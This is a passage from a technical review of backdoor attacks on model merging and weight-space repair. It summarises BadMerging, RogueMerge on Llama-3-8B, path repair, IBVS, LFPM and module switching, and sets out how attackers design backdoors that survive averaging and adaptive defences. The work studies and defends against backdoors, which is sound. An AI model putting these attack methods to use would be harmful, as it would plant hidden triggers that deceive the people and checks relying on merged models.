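Real features follow the line only roughly. Zhang and colleagues show an image that gets the attacker's label at 0 and 1 but not at 0.3. They attribute this to a non-linear decision boundary, but with dot products the boundary between two classes is flat, so a likelier cause is that the features stray from the line. Either way, the attacker fixes the problem by also training on mixtures of the features from the two ends. This probably pushes triggered images deeper into the attacker's class, so their features can stray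 further from the line without changing the label.

The table shows what each part contributes. The first two result columns use CIFAR-100 with task arithmetic, and the others vary the merging rule or the attacker's dataset. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

| Attack | ASR of the attacker's own model | ASR after merging | ASR after merging with TIES | ASR after merging, ImageNet-100 |
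|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BadNets | 100% | 4.99% | 1.98% | 1.09% |
| Trigger that misleads the base, nothing else | 0.45% | 18.2% | 52.27% | 34% |
| Training on mixed features, ordinary trigger | 100% | 21.76% | 5.24% | 5.96% |
| Both (BadMerging) | 100% | 98.14% | 99.26% | 99.98% |

The two parts of the attack are much stronger together than their separate results suggest. The victim also couldn't detect the attack with ordinary tests, because the merged model's average clean accuracy was 76.4% with the attack and 76.5% without it.

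### The weakness that the clean partners supply

The second row of the table is the most informative one for a defender. In that variant the attacker's own model has an ASR of 0.45%, so it behaves like any clean CIFAR-100 model. Zhang and colleagues also measured the same kind of trigger on the five other models merged without any CIFAR-100 model at all, where its ASR was 96.44%. Putting the three merges side by side gives:

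- five clean models for other tasks: 96.44%
- the same five plus a CIFAR-100 model without a backdoor: 18.2%
- the same five plus the attacker's CIFAR-100 model: 98.14%

The attacker's model raises the ASR by less than two points. The base model already had the weakness, and ordinary fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 would have corrected most of it. The attacker gains mainly by providing a CIFAR-100 model that lacks this correction. The other five models do not correct the weakness either, because they were never trained on CIFAR-100. Their task vectors hardly overlap with one for CIFAR-100, since the average cosine similarity between task vectors for different tasks is 0.042.

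Weight-space repair assumes that the weakness lies in the tampered weights, so that bringing in untampered ones must help. Here, part of it lies in the clean partners. The toy calculation for film reviews can show how much that matters. Let $m_0$ be the margin by which the clean partners prefer the attacker's label on a triggered input, $m_1$ the suspect's margin, and $c$ the suspect's share of the average:

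$$m(c) = (1-c)\,m_0 + c\,m_1.$$

With $m_0 = -4$ and $m_1 = 6$, as before, the backdoor fails once $c$ is below 0.4, so averaging three models is enough to disable it. If the trigger misleads clean models enough to raise $m_0$ to $-1$, $c$ has to be below one seventh, and the backdoor survives an average of six models. If $m_0$ is positive, the backdoor survives no matter how many models are averaged.

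BadMerging's trigger is what Pawlak and colleagues call an inherent trigger, as opposed to an "injected" one, which only a backdoored model has learned. An attacker can always look for inherent triggers, because anyone who fine-tunes a public base model has full access to its weights. Pawlak and colleagues consider this access the core vulnerability in model merging. In their experiments, adding more clean models to a merge weakened inherent triggers when the models were all for one task, but not when they were for different tasks.

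Fine-tuning on the task does not always provide the correction. Zhang and colleagues also attacked tasks that the attacker's model had not been trained for. The attacker chose a class from another task, such as the car model "Acura RL", and needed only a few pictures of it. Merging only the clean models, including one trained on cars, produced a model that labelled 61% of triggered car pictures as Acura RLs. Adding the attacker's CIFAR-100 model to the merge raised this to 96%. *From Parameters to Feature Space* reports that, in its own version of this test, a car model that the attacker had not touched gave the attacker's label to 79% of triggered pictures before any merging. That model had been lightly fine-tuned, so it may have stayed close enough to the base model to keep most of the base model's weakness.

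### From merging skills to averaging for repair

Almost all of these merges combined models with different skills. When a defender averages models for one task instead, the suspect model gets a smaller coefficient, and every clean model has had some training that counteracts the trigger. Both differences should help the defender.

Zhang and colleagues varied the pool size but kept the coefficient at 0.3, whereas a plain average of eight models would have used 0.125. Their experiment therefore gives little evidence about the effect of the smaller coefficient. The ASR was 100% with two tasks, 99.89% with four, 98.14% with six and 92.52% with eight. Because the suspect's strength stayed the same, this decline must come from other models interfering with the backdoor.

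BadMerging also includes the closest test to defensive averaging. The test follows the model-soup recipe of Wortsman and colleagues, taking the plain mean of one backdoored model and a growing number of clean ones, all fine-tuned for the same task. The ASR of older attacks quickly fell to zero. BadMerging's ASR also declined but stayed above 90%, both with the plain mean and with RegMean, which weights the models so that the merged layers reproduce each model's internal values.

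Pawlak and colleagues repeated the attack in this setting and got very different results. The table gives their ASRs for BadMerging and for a stronger version they developed. Each merge contained one backdoored model. The merges of six models used a coefficient of 0.2, slightly above the 1/6 of a plain mean, and the merges of ten were plain means.

| Merge | BadMerging, CIFAR-100 | BadMerging, ImageNet-100 | Stronger version, CIFAR-100 | Stronger version, ImageNet-100 |
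|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six models, different tasks | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Six models, same task | 34.9% | 97.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Ten models, same task | 27.3% | 84.0% | 97.2% | 100% |
| Ten larger vision transformers, same task | 0.1% | 0.3% | 32.2% | 94.1% |
| Ten ConvNeXt models, same task | 11.0% | 4.0% | 100% | 100% |

The first two rows give the cleanest comparison between the two settings, since the number of models and the coefficient are the same. On CIFAR-100, replacing five models for other tasks with five for the same task cut the ASR from almost 100% to 35%. On ImageNet-100, it made almost no difference. This fits the ablation, in which an ordinary ImageNet-100 model still gave the attacker's label to 5.8% of triggered images, compared with 0.45% for CIFAR-100. Fine-tuning on ImageNet-100 seems to correct less of the base model's weakness than fine-tuning on CIFAR-100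 does.

The most likely reason one study found more than 90% and the other 27% is that their triggers were meant to mislead different models. For merges within one task, Zhang and colleagues aimed the trigger at a clean model they had fine-tuned for that task, which is a good stand-in for the defender's partners. Pawlak and colleagues define inherent triggers by their effect on the pretrained base, and a trigger aimed at the base would be much less effective against fine-tuned partners. The choice of target class may also matter. Pawlak and colleagues report means over five classes, with a standard deviation of 12 points on CIFAR-100, while Zhang and colleagues used the single class "aquarium fish" by default.

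If this explanation is right, the higher figure is the relevant one for a defender, because an attacker who expects people to average models for one task can prepare for that without inside knowledge.

The evidence on model size is the most encouraging. Even in skill-combining merges, BadMerging was somewhat weaker on ViT-L/14, the largest of the three vision transformers that Zhang and colleagues tested. With task arithmetic, the ASR fell from 98.1% to 94.5% when the attacker targeted their own task, and from 96.3% to 88.4% when they targeted the car task. In averages of ten ViT-L/14 models for one task, the attack disappeared. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the model is more robust because it has three times as many parameters. Pawlak and colleagues point instead to the size of the squares into which the model cuts an image before processing it. Their trigger was 22 pixels wide, so it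 fitted inside one square of the smaller model but not inside the 14-pixel squares of ViT-L/14. If that is the reason, the protection would be an accident of trigger size, and an attacker might get round it.

These gains are fragile, as the stronger version in the table shows. Pawlak and colleagues combine several backdoor vectors into a "sparse backdoor vector", which keeps only the weight changes whose signs agree in all of them. With five vectors, the ASR in the average of ten small models rose from 27% to 97% on CIFAR-100, and clean accuracy stayed at 89.7%. The method even strengthened an ordinary BadNets trigger, which had been harmless in these averages. Its ASR rose from 0.2% to 12% on CIFAR-100 and from 0.3% to 29% on ImageNet-100. In the merges of six, the trigger's ASR reached 100% on both datasets.

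This strength may come partly from the size of the combined backdoor vector. The method adds the backdoor vectors together, and a backdoor at five times its normal strength still has half its normal strength after averaging ten models. Size is probably not the only cause, because a random selection of weights from the same sum reached only 36% on CIFAR-100. A defender who has the base model can measure the length of each model's task vector and treat a model as suspect if its vector is much longer than the others. If size does matter, shortening that vector to match the others would remove some of the backdoor's advantage.

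Given these results, the fourth premise fails for image classifiers built on CLIP. One prepared model among ten can be enough for a backdoor to survive averaging, even when the other nine are clean and trained for the same task. The results do not show that the text classifiers of Arora and colleagues are equally exposed. An attacker can adjust the pixels of a patch smoothly until it misleads the base model, but words are discrete and cannot be adjusted this way. Zhang and colleagues sketch a version of the attack for text but leave it to future work.

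### Later attacks and the step to text generation

Later attacks changed what the attacker needs. LoBAM (Yin and colleagues, 2024) is for attackers with little computing power. The attacker fine-tunes with LoRA and makes up for the weaker backdoor by enlarging the difference between a backdoored and a clean model. *From Parameters to Feature Space* tested LoBAM on a merge of six CLIP models for different tasks and measured an ASR of 86% on the car task. BadTV (Hsu and colleagues, 2025) concerns people who download task vectors and add them to a model themselves. According to Pawlak and colleagues, it shows that a third party's task vector can bring hidden functions into a merged model without access to the training data. Merge Hijacking (Yuan and colleagues, 2025) extended such attacks to large language models.

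*RogueMerge* tested LoBAM and Merge Hijacking on models that generate text. The researchers fine-tuned four copies of Llama-3-8B, one each for instruction following, mathematics, multilingual questions and medical questions. The instruction-following model was the attacker's. The researchers merged the four models using several merging rules and measured the ASR on triggered prompts from the attacker's task and from the other tasks. The figures are averages over four rules.

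| Attack | ASR on the attacker's task | ASR on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on triggered examples | 0% | 0% |
| Merge Hijacking | 0% | 0% |
| LoBAM | 22.5% | 51.9% |
| RogueMerge | 100% | 99.3% |

*RogueMerge* gives three reasons why the older methods do poorly. The most basic is the form of the output. The features of a triggered input can move quite far without changing a classifier's label, but one wrong word can spoil a generated answer. If each token (a word or part of a word) in a 20-token malicious answer has a 95% chance of being correct after merging, the whole answer appears only about 36% of the time.

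Another reason is that LoBAM and Merge Hijacking compute the malicious weight change once, for a fixed situation, while the real coefficients and partner models vary. The last is that an attacker has only a limited set of example prompts, while users will write many others. RogueMerge accounts for both problems by training a malicious model to keep working across a range of coefficients, with slightly altered prompts, and under the most damaging disturbance within a certain range. Its comparison omits BadMerging because it excludes attacks whose mechanism does not suit text generation.

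RogueMerge succeeded even though the merged model had an ASR of 0% without the attacker's contribution, which means the clean partners did not share the weakness. An inherent trigger makes a backdoor much easier to preserve, but an attacker can do without one by training the malicious weights to withstand interference. Even a defender who knew the trigger could not rule out a backdoor that survives merging just by checking that the partners ignore the trigger.

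These results are weaker evidence about averaging as a repair. The 0% for ordinary fine-tuning agrees with Arora and colleagues' finding that averaging with one benign model nearly removed a backdoor that produced a malicious string. But the partner models in *RogueMerge* had other skills, and the paper used merging rules that people use to combine skills. *RogueMerge* also ran the rival methods itself and had to adapt them for some of the comparisons. The closest evidence on plain averaging of language models suggests that backdoors don't survive it, since even the merging-conditional attack failed completely in an average of seven models. Testing RogueMerge on an average of three to ten models for one task would show whether its wider preparation lets the backdoor survive.

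### Subtracting a backdoor that the defender planted

If the clean partners share the weakness, more of them may not help, and the defender has to add something else. Pawlak and colleagues propose a cheap option called injection backdoor vector subtraction, or IBVS. The defender deliberately trains a model with a known backdoor, such as a white square in the corner of the image, and subtracts its backdoor vector $b_\square$ from the merged model:

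$$\theta' = \theta_{\text{merged}} - \lambda\, b_\square.$$

The defender does not need to know the attacker's trigger, target class or dataset, or even whether there is an attack. But IBVS assumes that the unknown backdoor has something in common with the white square. Pawlak and colleagues found some support for this. Adding a small amount of an ordinary BadNets vector to a model raised the ASR of a BadMerging trigger, so subtracting one might lower it. Backdoor vectors from inherent triggers were also more alike than those from injected ones, with cosine similarities of 0.60 to 0.72 against 0.39 to 0.47, although some of that similarity may come from how the vectors were computed.

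IBVS is the only one of these defences with results on averages of ten models for one task. The table gives the ASR before and after subtraction with $\lambda = 0.5$.

| Attack and type of model | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| BadMerging, small vision transformer | 27.3% → 11.1% | 84.0% → 50.7% |
| Sparse vector from three attacks, small vision transformer | 79.7% → 47.1% | 99.7% → 96.4% |
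| Sparse vector from five attacks, large vision transformer | 32.2% → 1.1% | 94.1% → 56.8% |
| Sparse vector from five attacks, ConvNeXt | 100% → 97.0% | 100% → 73.0% |

Clean accuracy fell by about one point at most, so the reduction is worth having, but in most of these cases the backdoor still worked on roughly half of the triggered images or more. A weaker subtraction lowers both clean accuracy and ASR by less. With $\lambda = 0.3$, BadMerging's ASR on ImageNet-100 was still 67%.

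None of these attacks was designed with IBVS in mind. The sparse vectors are stronger attacks, but they do not target the defence's assumption. An adaptive attacker would look for a backdoor that has as little as possible in common with a white square, and the results do not show how hard that is. Pawlak and colleagues describe IBVS as a simple baseline for further work, not a final solution.

### Training a partner that resists triggers

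*From Parameters to Feature Space* proposes a more expensive defence, linear feature path minimisation (LFPM). The last step is ordinary weight averaging. The defender mixes the suspect merged model $\theta_m$ with a single partner,

$$\theta' = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_m + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{anti}},$$

and uses $\alpha = 0.5$ against BadMerging. The difference is that the defender has trained this partner specifically to resist triggers. In the toy formula, that makes $m_0$ strongly negative again, so a half-and-half mixture can work where several ordinary partners would fail.

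The defender does not know the trigger, so they have to train with a substitute. LFPM first divides the merged model's features into those the model needs to classify clean images and those it doesn't. It then learns an addition to the input, called a visual prompt, that strongly changes the second group without changing the first. The reasoning is that a backdoor trigger acts in a similar way, having a large effect on the backdoored model without removing the image's real content.

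In the next stage, the defender trains the partner to give correct labels despite this prompt and the worst small variation of it. During training, the defender mixes the partner's features with the suspect model's and optimizes the partner so that the mixture produces the correct label. This assumes that averaging the weights roughly averages the features. The defender needs the base model and some labelled images, but not the data of the merged tasks. The experiments used 10,000 images from ImageNet.

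The researchers merged six CLIP models, each for a different task. The attacker supplied the CIFAR-100 model and targeted the car task. The table gives the average clean accuracy over the six tasks and the ASR on the car task. SAU is a repair method that trains on adversarial examples. SAM and PAM are training methods that favour solutions where small changes to the weights do little harm. The last column gives results for an attack the researchers built to defeat LFPM.

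| Defence | BadMerging: accuracy / ASR | LoBAM: accuracy / ASR | Adaptive attack: accuracy / ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% / 98.4% | 58.4% / 86.1% | 62.7% / 100.0% |
| IBVS | 42.9% / 64.2% | 38.8% / 8.6% | 44.0% / 80.1% |
| SAU | 47.0% / 63.0% | 49.2% / 7.3% | 54.9% / 99.2% |
| SAM | 40.6% / 10.0% | 53.7% / 3.2% | 41.1% / 32.3% |
| PAM | 46.7% / 4.4% | 52.2% / 3.1% | 49.1% / 18.1% |
| LFPM | 58.7% / 0.5% | 54.5% / 3.8% | 57.1% / 2.4% |

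LFPM has the lowest ASR and by far the highest accuracy of the five defences against BadMerging, but no clear advantage over SAM and PAM against LoBAM. Its accuracy loss against BadMerging averages five points but varies widely between tasks. Accuracy hardly changed on CIFAR-100 and pets, but fell from 62% to 46% on satellite images and from 43% to 33% on traffic signs. Satellite images look very different from the ordinary photographs in ImageNet, which may be why training on ImageNet did not preserve accuracy on them.

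*From Parameters to Feature Space* tested IBVS by subtracting the backdoor vector with a coefficient of 2.0, while Pawlak and colleagues used at most 0.5. Subtracting that much would explain much of the 21-point loss of accuracy. The researchers chose 2.0 as the best balance for their setting, which suggests that IBVS doesn't work well there at any strength, but the loss is weak evidence of how well IBVS works in an average of ten models for one task.

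SAM and PAM trained on the artificial prompts from LFPM's first stage. Their low ASRs suggest that these prompts account for much of the backdoor removal and that the second stage mainly preserves accuracy. The second stage affects the ASR more when the attacker adapts.

The adaptive attack targets both stages of LFPM. It makes the features of triggered images resemble those of clean images from the target class, to make the two harder to separate, and it trains on mixtures of features to help the backdoor survive the final averaging. Under this attack, LFPM's ASR rose only from 0.5% to 2.4%, while PAM's rose from 4% to 18% and SAU's from 63% to 99%. This is better evidence than exists for IBVS. But the defence's developers also designed the attack, and they had less reason than a real attacker to keep improving it. The attack also targets LFPM's general principles rather than training against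 a simulated copy of the defender's partner, which an attacker with the public base and ImageNet could try to produce.

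## Does path repair hold when the attacker expects it?

An attacker who expects averaging knows roughly what the defender will do with the published weights, because a mean is a fixed formula. Path repair is harder to prepare for because the attacker chooses the endpoints $w_1$ and $w_2$, but the defender then trains a third set of weights, $\theta$, on data the attacker has never seen. The fifth premise is that training $\theta$ removes the backdoor, whatever the attacker did to the endpoints. Zhao and colleagues tested this premise in the paper that introduced path repair, and their test is still the most direct.

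### An attacker who poisons a whole path

In this test the attacker knows that the defender will train a curve, and knows the loss function, but cannot tamper with the defender's clean images. The attacker trains two VGG networks on the same CIFAR-10 data, with the trigger in 10% of the images, and then trains a curve between them on that poisoned data. Unlike the defender, the attacker lets the endpoints move as well:

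$$\min_{w_1,\,w_2,\,\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim U(0,1)}\big[\ell_{\text{poisoned}}(\phi_\theta(t))\big].$$

The attacker publishes the two endpoint models and keeps $\theta$ private. The trigger failed on fewer than 5% of test inputs at every point on the attacker's curve, so at least one path between the published models keeps the backdoor.

The defender then trained a new curve between the same endpoints on clean images, and most models between $t = 0.25$ and $t = 0.75$ on that curve had lost the backdoor. For an ordinary pair of backdoored networks, the repaired range had run from about $t = 0.1$ to $t = 0.9$, so the attack reduced it from about 80% of the curve to about 50%. The point $t = 0.1$, which had worked well for the ordinary pair, is now outside the repaired range.

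Zhao and colleagues give detailed results for $t = 0.27$, where the mixture is 53% $w_1$, 39% $\theta$ and 7% $w_2$. The defender's own $\theta$ makes up about twice as much of this mixture as it does at $t = 0.1$.

| Clean images | Path repair: accuracy / ASR | Fine-tuning: accuracy / ASR | Pruning, then fine-tuning: accuracy / ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 90% / 3.8% | 88% / 4.1% | 87% / 29% |
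| 1,000 | 87% / 2.9% | 84% / 4.6% | 85% / 48% |
| 500 | 83% / 3.6% | 82% / 4.4% | 83% / 69% |
| 250 | 81% / 4.2% | 80% / 3.9% | 81% / 77% |
| 50 | 75% / 5.6% | 69% / 5.9% | 79% / 81% |

Path repair and plain fine-tuning removed the backdoor about equally well, but path repair kept one to three points more clean accuracy, or six points more with only 50 images.

That advantage may be larger in practice, because fine-tuning depends heavily on its settings. In a separate test with an ordinary backdoor and 1,000 clean images, fine-tuning at a low learning rate gave better clean accuracy than the path but left an ASR of about 40%. A higher learning rate removed the backdoor faster but could reduce clean accuracy more. A defender who cannot measure the ASR has no good way to choose between the two rates. Path training seems less sensitive to its settings. Zhao and colleagues trained ten curves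 between ordinary backdoored ResNets, with different starting points and learning rates. With 2,500 images, clean accuracy averaged 87% with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, and the ASR averaged 1.2% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points.

They also tried a path-aware version of another attack, which edits the weights so that four particular images get wrong labels. At least three of the four errors occurred everywhere on the attacker's path, but the defender's new path removed nearly all of them.

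### What this attacker did not try

The attacker made sure that a bad path exists, but did nothing to make the defender's training find it. Suppose one number $b$ in $\theta$ affects only triggered inputs, so the clean loss doesn't depend on it, and the backdoor works if $b = 1$ and fails if $b = 0$. Training on poisoned data pushes $b$ towards 1, while training on clean data leaves it unchanged or moves it as a side effect of other changes. An attacker who has found a path with $b = 1$ still doesn't know where the defender will end up. A more capable attacker would look for endpoints from which clean training tends to keep the backdoor, and check each attempt by simulating the defence.

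Keeping the clean images private probably offers little protection against such an attacker, because anybody who can train a CIFAR-10 classifier has plenty of similar images to rehearse the repair with. The ten ResNet curves vary little, which helps a defender who wants a predictable result but also suggests that a rehearsal would resemble the real repair.

The defender's clean images must not include triggered ones, though, because these can preserve the backdoor. The attacker's own path, trained on data with 10% triggered images, kept the backdoor at every point. A defender who collects images from the same public source as the attacker could inadvertently help preserve it.

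Another limitation is that this backdoor was easy to remove. Fine-tuning alone brought it down to about 4%, so the experiment couldn't show how well path repair works against a backdoor that resists fine-tuning. The trigger was a white block in the bottom right corner of the image, and its position may have mattered. In *Neural Attention Distillation*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a small WideResNet with a BadNets trigger in the same corner, and the ASR fell from 100% to 17%. With a similar black-and-white square in the centre of the image, fine-tuning left the ASR at 91%.

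They suspect that clean images overwrite the centre less easily. They also suggest that shifting the training images, a common way to vary them, leaves black edges that may resemble a corner trigger and help the network unlearn it. They did not try path repair on the central square, which would be an obvious next test because moving the trigger takes almost no effort.

No stronger path-aware attack seems to have appeared since 2020. That could mean such attacks are difficult, or that nobody has tried very hard. Later studies have mostly tested path repair against attacks that were not designed with it in mind, and several of those attacks defeated it.

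### Two endpoints that are nearly the same model

An attacker can also weaken the repair by publishing two models that are almost identical. If both endpoints equal $w$, the Bezier formula reduces to

$$\phi_\theta(t) = w + 2t(1-t)\,(\theta - w).$$

The factor $2t(1-t)$ is at most one half, so the curve starts at the suspect model $w$, goes no more than halfway to $\theta$, and returns the same way. Every model on it is a weighted average in which $w$ counts for at least half. If training starts with $\theta$ close to $w$, the clean loss is already low, so training is unlikely to move $\theta$ far and path repair becomes an indirect form of fine-tuning.

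The path-aware attack may have partly had this effect, though it wasn't designed to. When Zhao and colleagues again added random noise on the scale of the difference between the endpoints, the path-aware pair had a clean accuracy of 35–38%, compared with 21–24% for the ordinary pair, possibly because training the endpoints together had brought them closer and so made the noise smaller.

A defender can detect near-identical endpoints by comparing their weights, but is then left with only one useful model. For this case, Zhao and colleagues propose the one-model version of their method, with a fine-tuned copy as the second endpoint. They tested it on a backdoored VGG network for CIFAR-10. Fine-tuning the copy on 2,000 images for 100 epochs removed the trigger's effect. On a curve trained with 250 images, the ASR had fallen to zero by $t = 0.25$, but clean accuracy there was lower than the fine-tuned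 copy's. In this example, the defender would have done better to deploy the fine-tuned copy directly.

Li, Lyu and colleagues tested one-model path repair on more attacks, with less favourable results. They gave the defender 5% of the clean training data and used the backdoored WideResNet as both endpoints, then repeated the test with a fine-tuned copy as the second endpoint. All six attacks had an ASR of at least 95% before repair. The table gives the ASR after each repair.

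| Attack | Trigger | Fine-tuning alone | Path, identical endpoints | Path, fine-tuned second endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | checkerboard in the corner | 17.2% | 4.7% | 6.0% |
| Trojan | small square computed from the network | 71.8% | 41.3% | 53.3% |
| Blend | random noise over the whole image | 36.6% | 64.3% | 70.7% |
| CL | corner grid with adversarial noise | 75.1% | 33.0% | 42.7% |
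| SIG | faint stripes | 9.2% | 1.6% | 7.3% |
| Refool | a reflection | 14.4% | 8.8% | 11.0% |
| Average | | 37.4% | 25.6% | 31.8% |

Even with identical endpoints, the path did better than fine-tuning on five of the six attacks, so training a curve can still help when there is only one model. But the attack success rate stayed above 30% for three attacks, and the proposed remedy made the result worse for all six.

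The choice of $t$ may have put the remedy at a disadvantage. The main results use $t = 0.3$. If Li, Lyu and colleagues used the same value here, the original model made up 49% of the mixture and the fine-tuned copy only 9%. At $t = 0.7$ those shares would be reversed. The fine-tuned copy's small share could explain why the remedy helped so little, but not why it did worse than using two identical endpoints.

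They attribute the three failures to triggers with complicated noise, which they say make the path harder to train. This is hard to accept as it stands, because the defender's training data contains no triggers. A more likely explanation is that some of these triggers depend on features the network also needs for clean images. For example, the Trojan trigger is a pattern chosen to strongly activate units the network already has, and training on clean images would tend to preserve those units. The experiments do not test this explanation.

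Increasing the clean data to 20% of the training set (10,000 images for CIFAR-10) let path repair stop almost all of the six attacks. But a defender with that much data has other good options, and fine-tuning also improved considerably.

The newer retest by Peng and colleagues found much worse results. They tried path repair on 32 combinations of dataset, attack and poisoning rate, half on CIFAR-10 and half on ImageNet-100, using 5% of the clean data. The ASR ended below 15% in only two, and in one of those the attack had never worked. In the other 30, it ended between 18% and 100%. Training the path sometimes strengthened the backdoor. In a clean-label attack on ImageNet-100, where the poisoned images keep their correct labels, the repair raised the ASR from 33% to 77%.

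Clean accuracy may explain part of the difference between the two studies. It fell by an average of 3.7 points in the 2021 replication, but in the 2025 retest it fell by at most half a point on CIFAR-10 and mostly rose on ImageNet-100. The 2025 curves may have stayed closer to the original model, keeping both its accuracy and its backdoor. If so, how far training moves the model matters more than moving it along a curve.

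Path repair had mixed results on image encoders, which turn images into features for classifiers to use. Peng and colleagues tested encoders trained on unlabeled CIFAR-10 images. The attack success rate (ASR) fell from 99.7% to 7.9% on one downstream task and from 98.8% to 0.5% on another, but it was still 65.6% on house numbers after repair.

Their own remedy, which reorders the copy's hidden units before training the curve, did far better: the ASR never exceeded 12.7% on any of the 32 combinations. One round was not enough, so they ran three, with a little fine-tuning between rounds. On ImageNet-100, this usually reduced clean accuracy by four to nine points.

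The theorem supporting the method gives an upper bound on the average loss along a curve and shows that this bound is higher when the endpoints' units are out of order. For triggered inputs, a higher bound allows the loss to be higher, which would make the backdoor fail, but does not guarantee it. An attacker could still look for a backdoor whose loss stays low along the reordered path, and the attacks in the comparison are all older than the method.

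### A trigger that changes with every image

Nguyen and Tran (2020) report in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* that path repair fails against their attack. This is surprising because the attack targets a weakness that path repair doesn't have. Many defences search for a single pattern that changes the label of any image. Nguyen and Tran defeat them by using a second network to generate a different trigger for each image, and by training the classifier to respond to a trigger only on the image it was made for. As they point out, path repair never searches for a pattern, so varying the trigger should not, in principle, be a problem for it.

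On CIFAR-10, Nguyen and Tran's ResNet had 94.7% clean accuracy and an ASR of 99.3%. When an image carried a trigger made for another image, the network still gave the correct label 88.2% of the time. They then trained curves between two tampered models using small sets of clean images, and plotted the error on clean images and the attack's failure rate at each $t$. A repaired model should have a low clean error and an attack failure rate near 100%. Instead, the two rates stayed close together along the whole curve. The largest gap was 20 percentage points, at $t = 0.5$ with 2,500 clean images.

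So the ASR of every model on the curve was at most 20 points below its clean accuracy. A model with 85% clean accuracy, for example, would have an ASR of at least 65%. In the successful repair of the ordinary VGG pair, the ASR was 87 points below the clean accuracy.

This result is harder to interpret because Nguyen and Tran do not say whether they trained the two tampered endpoint models independently. If the two are closely related, the experiment is another case of near-identical endpoints. If each had its own trigger generator, the result also depends on which generator made the test triggers, because triggers made for one model may not work on the other.

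The backdoor's design may also have made it durable. The attacker controls the whole training process, not just some of the data, and the classifier must compare the trigger with the rest of the image, so the backdoor probably shares many features with the ordinary task. When Nguyen and Tran strongly blurred the test images, clean accuracy fell from 94.7% to 35.2%, while the attack success rate stayed at 99.7%. If changing the weights had a similar effect, the classifier would lose its clean accuracy before it lost the backdoor. This evidence is only suggestive, because blurring images is quite different from changing weights.

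Methods other than path repair have worked against this backdoor. Lin and colleagues nearly eliminated an input-aware backdoor on CIFAR-10 by fusing a model with its own pruned copy. Peng and colleagues also tested this attack, and report that their reordering method brought the success rate of every attack below 15%. Defenders are therefore better off than they were in 2020, but no study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the original test with two endpoints known to be independent.

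### An attacker who prepares for module switching

Module switching, which builds a model by copying whole modules from different models, also depends on a choice that the attacker can't see. Li and colleagues tested what happens when the attacker knows one of the switching patterns. The attacker started from a BadNet model for SST-2, froze the modules that this pattern would discard, and continued training the others on poisoned data so that the backdoor would depend on the modules that survive. The adapted model had an ASR of 100% on its own.

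The defender merged it with an InsertSent model, but used two other patterns from searches with different random seeds. Each cell gives the ASR of the BadNet backdoor, then that of the InsertSent backdoor.

| Method | With the ordinary BadNet model | With the adapted BadNet model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 56.3% / 7.4% | 59.8% / 9.2% |
| Second pattern | 39.0% / 8.0% | 21.3% / 7.2% |
| Third pattern | 39.4% / 20.6% | 57.5% / 5.4% |

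Against the adapted attacker, the mean attack success rate over the two backdoors was 14.3% with the second pattern and 31.5% with the third, compared with 34.5% for plain averaging. Li and colleagues conclude that changing the pattern protects the defender.

The defence's success depended mostly on the random seed, and the means obscure this. The attacker prepared only the BadNet model. Its backdoor kept an ASR of 57.5% with the third pattern, hardly less than with plain averaging. With the second pattern, the ASR was 21.3%, lower than for the ordinary BadNet model.

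The experiment also lacks the most basic comparison, the result when the defender uses the pattern that the attacker prepared for. Without it, readers can't tell whether secrecy helps or the attack was simply weak. The test would show that secrecy helps if the backdoor survived with that pattern and failed with others, but not if it failed with all of them.

Preparing modules in advance may still help an attacker, even though Li and colleagues found that only 10 of 144 module positions are the same in all three patterns. The defender also considers each pattern's mirror image, so one of the two always contains at least half of the prepared modules. For example, if the attacker has prepared 72 modules and a new pattern takes 20 of them, its mirror image takes the other 52. The defence then relies on its selection step to avoid the worse candidate, and an attacker could try to fool that step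 as well.

### What a fair adaptive test would require

An attacker should be able to prepare for the whole defence, including any step that uses clean data or random numbers. For path repair, the attacker would train a new curve for each attempt and judge the attempt by the ASR of the model that the defender would deploy. For the method of Peng and colleagues, the attacker would also rehearse the reordering, which they can approximate because it depends only on the suspect model's weights and clean images.

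The defender may keep a random seed secret, but the attacker should be assumed to know how the defender uses it. An attacker facing module switching would therefore prepare for many switching patterns at once. Much of the strength of BadMerging and RogueMerge similarly comes from preparing for a range of merging coefficients instead of guessing one. An attack on a single known pattern is closer to an ordinary BadNets attack, in which the attacker assumes nobody will change the model.

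Each test also needs a case where the attacker has guessed everything correctly. For path repair, the defender in that case would use the same images, settings and random seed as the attacker's rehearsal. If the backdoor survives there, its failure under other conditions is evidence about the defence. The path-aware attack had a weaker check. It worked on the attacker's own poisoned curve, which the defender would never train.

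The test should include at least one backdoor that survives fine-tuning, because otherwise it can't show what the path adds. The central square from *Neural Attention Distillation* would be a good candidate. The test should also cover independent endpoints and closely related ones, since an attacker who publishes both models can choose either.

An attack whose trigger is hard for an earlier defence to handle is not necessarily adaptive against a new one. Li and colleagues also tested module switching against Adaptive-Patch, an attack they acknowledge was not designed for their method. When they merged a model carrying this backdoor with a BadNet vision transformer, module switching left a mean ASR of 15.2%, compared with 20.9% for plain averaging. This is useful evidence about a difficult backdoor, but it doesn't show what an attacker who had studied module switching could do.

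The results should include the worst case over random seeds and the ASR at a value of $t$ that the defender chose without knowing the trigger. It would also help if someone other than the defence's developers built the attack and kept improving it after it first failed.

The rehearsal takes too little computation for that to be a good reason to leave it out. Zhao and colleagues trained their curves for 100 epochs on at most 2,500 images. That is at most 250,000 images in total, equal to five passes through the CIFAR-10 training set, so an attacker with enough computing power to train the two endpoints can also rehearse the repair many times.

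## Is the repaired model still useful, and can the defender tell?

A repair can remove the backdoor and still fail the defender if it damages the model's ordinary skill or works only at a point the defender cannot identify. The sixth premise is that neither happens. Most results so far come from researchers who knew the trigger, so the results are better evidence that a good point exists than that a defender would find it.

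### Accuracy and the amount of clean data

Averaging models for the same task barely reduces clean accuracy. Arora and colleagues tested six-model averages on four text datasets and found them at most 0.6 points less accurate than the backdoored models they combined. On OLID, a collection of tweets labelled offensive or not, the average was one point more accurate.

Path repair is different because its accuracy depends on how many clean images the defender has. The table lists clean accuracy, then ASR, for the four pairs of backdoored networks that Zhao and colleagues repaired.

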